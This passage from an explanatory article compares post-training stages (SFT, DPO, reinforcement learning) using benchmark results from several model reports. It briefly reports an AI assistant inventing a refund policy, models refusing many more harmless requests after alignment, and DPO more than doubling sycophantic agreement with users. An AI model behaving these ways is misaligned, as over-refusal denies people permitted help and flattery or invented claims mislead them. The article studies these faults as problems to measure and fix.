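| IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| PopQA | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO produced the whole improvement in chat, and reinforcement learning then reversed about a third of it. Reinforcement learning helped most in competition mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The safety score was highest after SFT alone, which fits the evidence that refusals are easy to teach by imitation. The Think model of the same size, by contrast, scored only 64.8 on safety after SFT and 65.3 after DPO, then reached 83.6 after a long run of reinforcement learning.

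Small differences in such tables mean little. When Ettinger and colleagues repeated their evaluations, the standard deviation averaged 0.25 points on MATH, 0.88 on IFEval and 1.24 on AlpacaEval. Their report also gives two IFEval scores, 80.6 and 82.3, for the larger Think model after DPO.

### When more imitation made the model worse

The same report contains a comparison much like the shop's two-copy experiment. The developers started with a seven-billion-parameter Think model that had already been through SFT. Qwen3 32B wrote a preferred answer to each new prompt, and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote a rejected one. The developers then trained one copy of the Think model further on the preferred answers with SFT, and another on the pairs with DPO.

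| Training | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on preferred answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

SFT on the preferred answers lowered all ten scores, while DPO, which paired those answers with worse ones, raised seven and lowered three. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the model had learned almost all it could from imitation, and they give this as their reason for using pairs.

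They suspect that the preferred answers were weaker than the data the model had already seen. This is less obvious than in Geng and colleagues' experiments, because Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on these benchmarks, well above the model it was teaching. However, much of the earlier SFT data had been checked for correctness, while the preferred answers had been filtered only for topic and mentions of other developers' models. A lower learning rate might also have limited the damage from SFT, but that alone would probably not have produced DPO's gains, since a model that hardly changes stays near 70.3.

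The developers built these pairs without having to identify any mistakes. They assumed that the smaller model's answer was worse and deliberately left its errors in. Pairs like these can improve reasoning in general, but they would contain the 90-day form only by chance, so the shop would still need its own examples of that mistake.

DPO also gave reinforcement learning a better starting point. On a similar set of scores, the model averaged 70.1 after SFT alone, 71.9 after SFT and RLVR, 72.7 after SFT and DPO, and 74.1 after all three stages. These are single runs, so the exact differences are uncertain. DPO lowered the model's entropy, yet the model solved more AIME problems than the SFT version even when both had up to 32 attempts. Lower entropy therefore doesn't always mean that a model has lost useful alternatives.

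### The model's own worst answers

Apertus 1.5, which Swiss public institutions released in 2026, was trained in a different order, with reinforcement learning before DPO. The developers used one group of benchmarks to guide their decisions and kept six others out of development.

| Benchmark | 8B: SFT | 8B: RLVR | 8B: DPO | 70B: SFT | 70B: RLVR | 70B: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 35.2 | 39.7 | 44.6 | 38.0 | 45.8 | 52.8 |
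| IFEval | 80.2 | 85.8 | 89.6 | 83.5 | 90.8 | 89.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 20.0 | 20.6 | 32.7 | 22.6 | 25.9 | 59.4 |
| Development average | 47.3 | 49.3 | 54.8 | 52.2 | 55.3 | 61.2 |
| Held-out average | 48.2 | 50.2 | 52.6 | 53.2 | 55.7 | 56.4 |

DPO added 5.5 points to the smaller model and 5.9 to the larger one on the development benchmarks, but only 2.4 and 0.7 on the held-out benchmarks. Part of the difference may come from choosing settings that suited the development benchmarks. The held-out group also has no tests of chat or tool use, two areas where DPO helped most.

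The developers tried two sources of pairs. For the fixed pairs, 24 models answered every prompt. One of them, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, scored all the answers from one to five, and the best and worst for each prompt became a pair. Xu and colleagues paired answers this way because it had worked better than other ways of pairing, and they cite the delta learning hypothesis in support. The preferred answers averaged 4.90 and the rejected ones 1.13. The scoring model had written 21.6% of the preferred answers, so the scores may be biased towards its own answers. In online DPO, the model being trained writes 8 or 12 answers to each prompt, and a judge picks the most and least helpful.

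They compared the two on the 70-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning. Degenerate outputs are broken ones, such as text that gets stuck repeating itself.

| | Before DPO | Fixed pairs | Online DPO | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 54.0 | 56.1 | 55.5 | 55.6 |
| Chat | 19.5 | 39.5 | 24.2 | 24.4 |
| Degenerate outputs | 10.6% | 10.6% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Mean length in tokens | 253 | 501 | 231 | 242 |

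Fixed pairs gave the best average but left the share of broken outputs unchanged, while online DPO removed about four fifths of them. This is probably because the fixed pairs contained other models' failures, and online DPO penalised this model's own. Fixed pairs also doubled the length of the answers, which complicates the comparison because a longer answer has more chances to go wrong. The result is still some of the most useful evidence for the shop in any developer's report, because it tracks a specific fault instead of general quality. The released 70B model was trained on fixed pairs first and then with online DPO, and 3.3% of its outputs were degenerate.

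Both kinds of DPO needed suitable settings to work. When the developers applied the smaller model's online settings to an earlier 70B model, its answers shrank from 280 to 160 tokens and its coding score fell from 60.5 to 44.3. A lower learning rate and a larger $\beta$ prevented this.

For the fixed pairs, their main safeguard was to divide by length, not to add an SFT term. If $\Delta\ell^+$ and $\Delta\ell^-$ are the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities relative to the reference model, and $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the answers' lengths, the margin becomes

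$$\beta\left(\frac{\Delta\ell^+}{n^+} - \frac{\Delta\ell^-}{n^-}\right)$$

They set $\beta$ to 25. For two answers of 250 tokens, this has the same effect as the usual 0.1, because 25 divided by 250 is 0.1. In tests on an earlier 8B model, the best version of this loss raised the average by 5.5 points, compared with 4.1 for the best version of ordinary DPO.

Those tests also show that a high average score can hide a decline on an individual test. On ToxiGen, a test for toxic language on which higher scores are better, the earlier model scored 78.5 before DPO. The ten ordinary DPO runs with the best averages scored between 56.8 and 73.6. The released models did not have this problem, and DPO raised the smaller one's score from 73.3 to 81.9. But Xu and colleagues report that both models refused many more harmless requests after the alignment stages.

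The smaller model went through one more stage, which used criticism instead of pairs. The model answers a prompt, and a judge explains how the answer could better follow a published charter of principles. The developers then add the criticism to the prompt, compute the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its original answer, and train it towards those probabilities without the criticism. This can make a bad phrase less probable and a suitable replacement more probable in the same step. The model's score for following the charter rose from 56.8 to 66.7, while its MATH score fell from 44.6 to 41.4.

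### DPO beside reinforcement learning

Developers of open models still use DPO in late 2026, but it is one option among several. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, trains its own models with Tülu 3's three stages. Much of Apertus 1.5's chat ability comes from DPO.

Other developers skip direct preference optimisation. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that goes directly from SFT to RLVR. The developers could check every training prompt with a program, so they saw no need for a reward model, whose errors might dominate training. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with an open reward model for questions that no program can check. It takes prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, but does not train on the dataset's pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Reward models normally learn from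 such pairs, so rejected answers probably still influence the result indirectly.

A handful of reports can't establish how common each recipe is, especially among companies that publish little, but they do show that developers who drop DPO can still use negative feedback. Mellum 2 and Olmo 3 both use variants of GRPO. Ettinger and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because it gives too much weight to very easy or very hard questions. Without that division, if nine of ten answers are correct, the wrong one gets a weight of −0.9 and each correct one gets 0.1, so training still pushes the wrong answer down nine times as hard as it pushes each correct one up.

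Imitation can still compete on factual accuracy, which matters most to the shop. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) evaluated Olmo 3's seven-billion-parameter Instruct model after each stage of training. DPO increased both the number of claims supported by evidence and the number of refusals, and RLVR then raised the share of claims that were supported. The researchers also trained the same base model with SFT alone, on answers rewritten to match what the model already knew. On WildHalu, a test of factual accuracy, this version had a higher share of supported claims than any of the Olmo checkpoints, and about as many supported claims in total. Goldberg's warning about teaching a model answers it has not learned seems to have been practical advice, since careful demonstrations did at least as well on this test as two further stages with negative feedback.

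### Mistakes that training never samples

Negative feedback can directly lower the probability of a bad answer only if the answer appears in training and is marked as bad. In online training, rare mistakes often don't appear. If the shop's assistant mentions the 90-day form once in a thousand replies and training samples eight replies per prompt, only about 0.8% of these groups of eight will contain the mistake, so the other 99.2% will give no example of it to penalise.

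A developer of a general-purpose model is even less likely to sample this mistake. The reinforcement learning run for the smaller Apertus model produced about a million answers, but the prompts were mostly about mathematics, code, puzzles and instructions with checkable constraints. None would have been about this shop's refunds. The check also has to cover the mistake. A program that compares only the final number with the right result would give full marks to a correct sum followed by an invented policy.

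Preference pairs can strengthen a bad habit that nobody was looking for. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3's smaller Instruct model agreed with users when it should not have. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. In about half of the DPO pairs, the preferred answer was simply the one from the stronger of two models. Training on those pairs alone produced more of this agreement than training only on pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. The stronger model's answers may have been more agreeable as well as better. The shop could test its assistant for this habit with a customer who insists that the 90-day form exists.

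Developers with far more resources also miss problems before deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations and improve the model's training.
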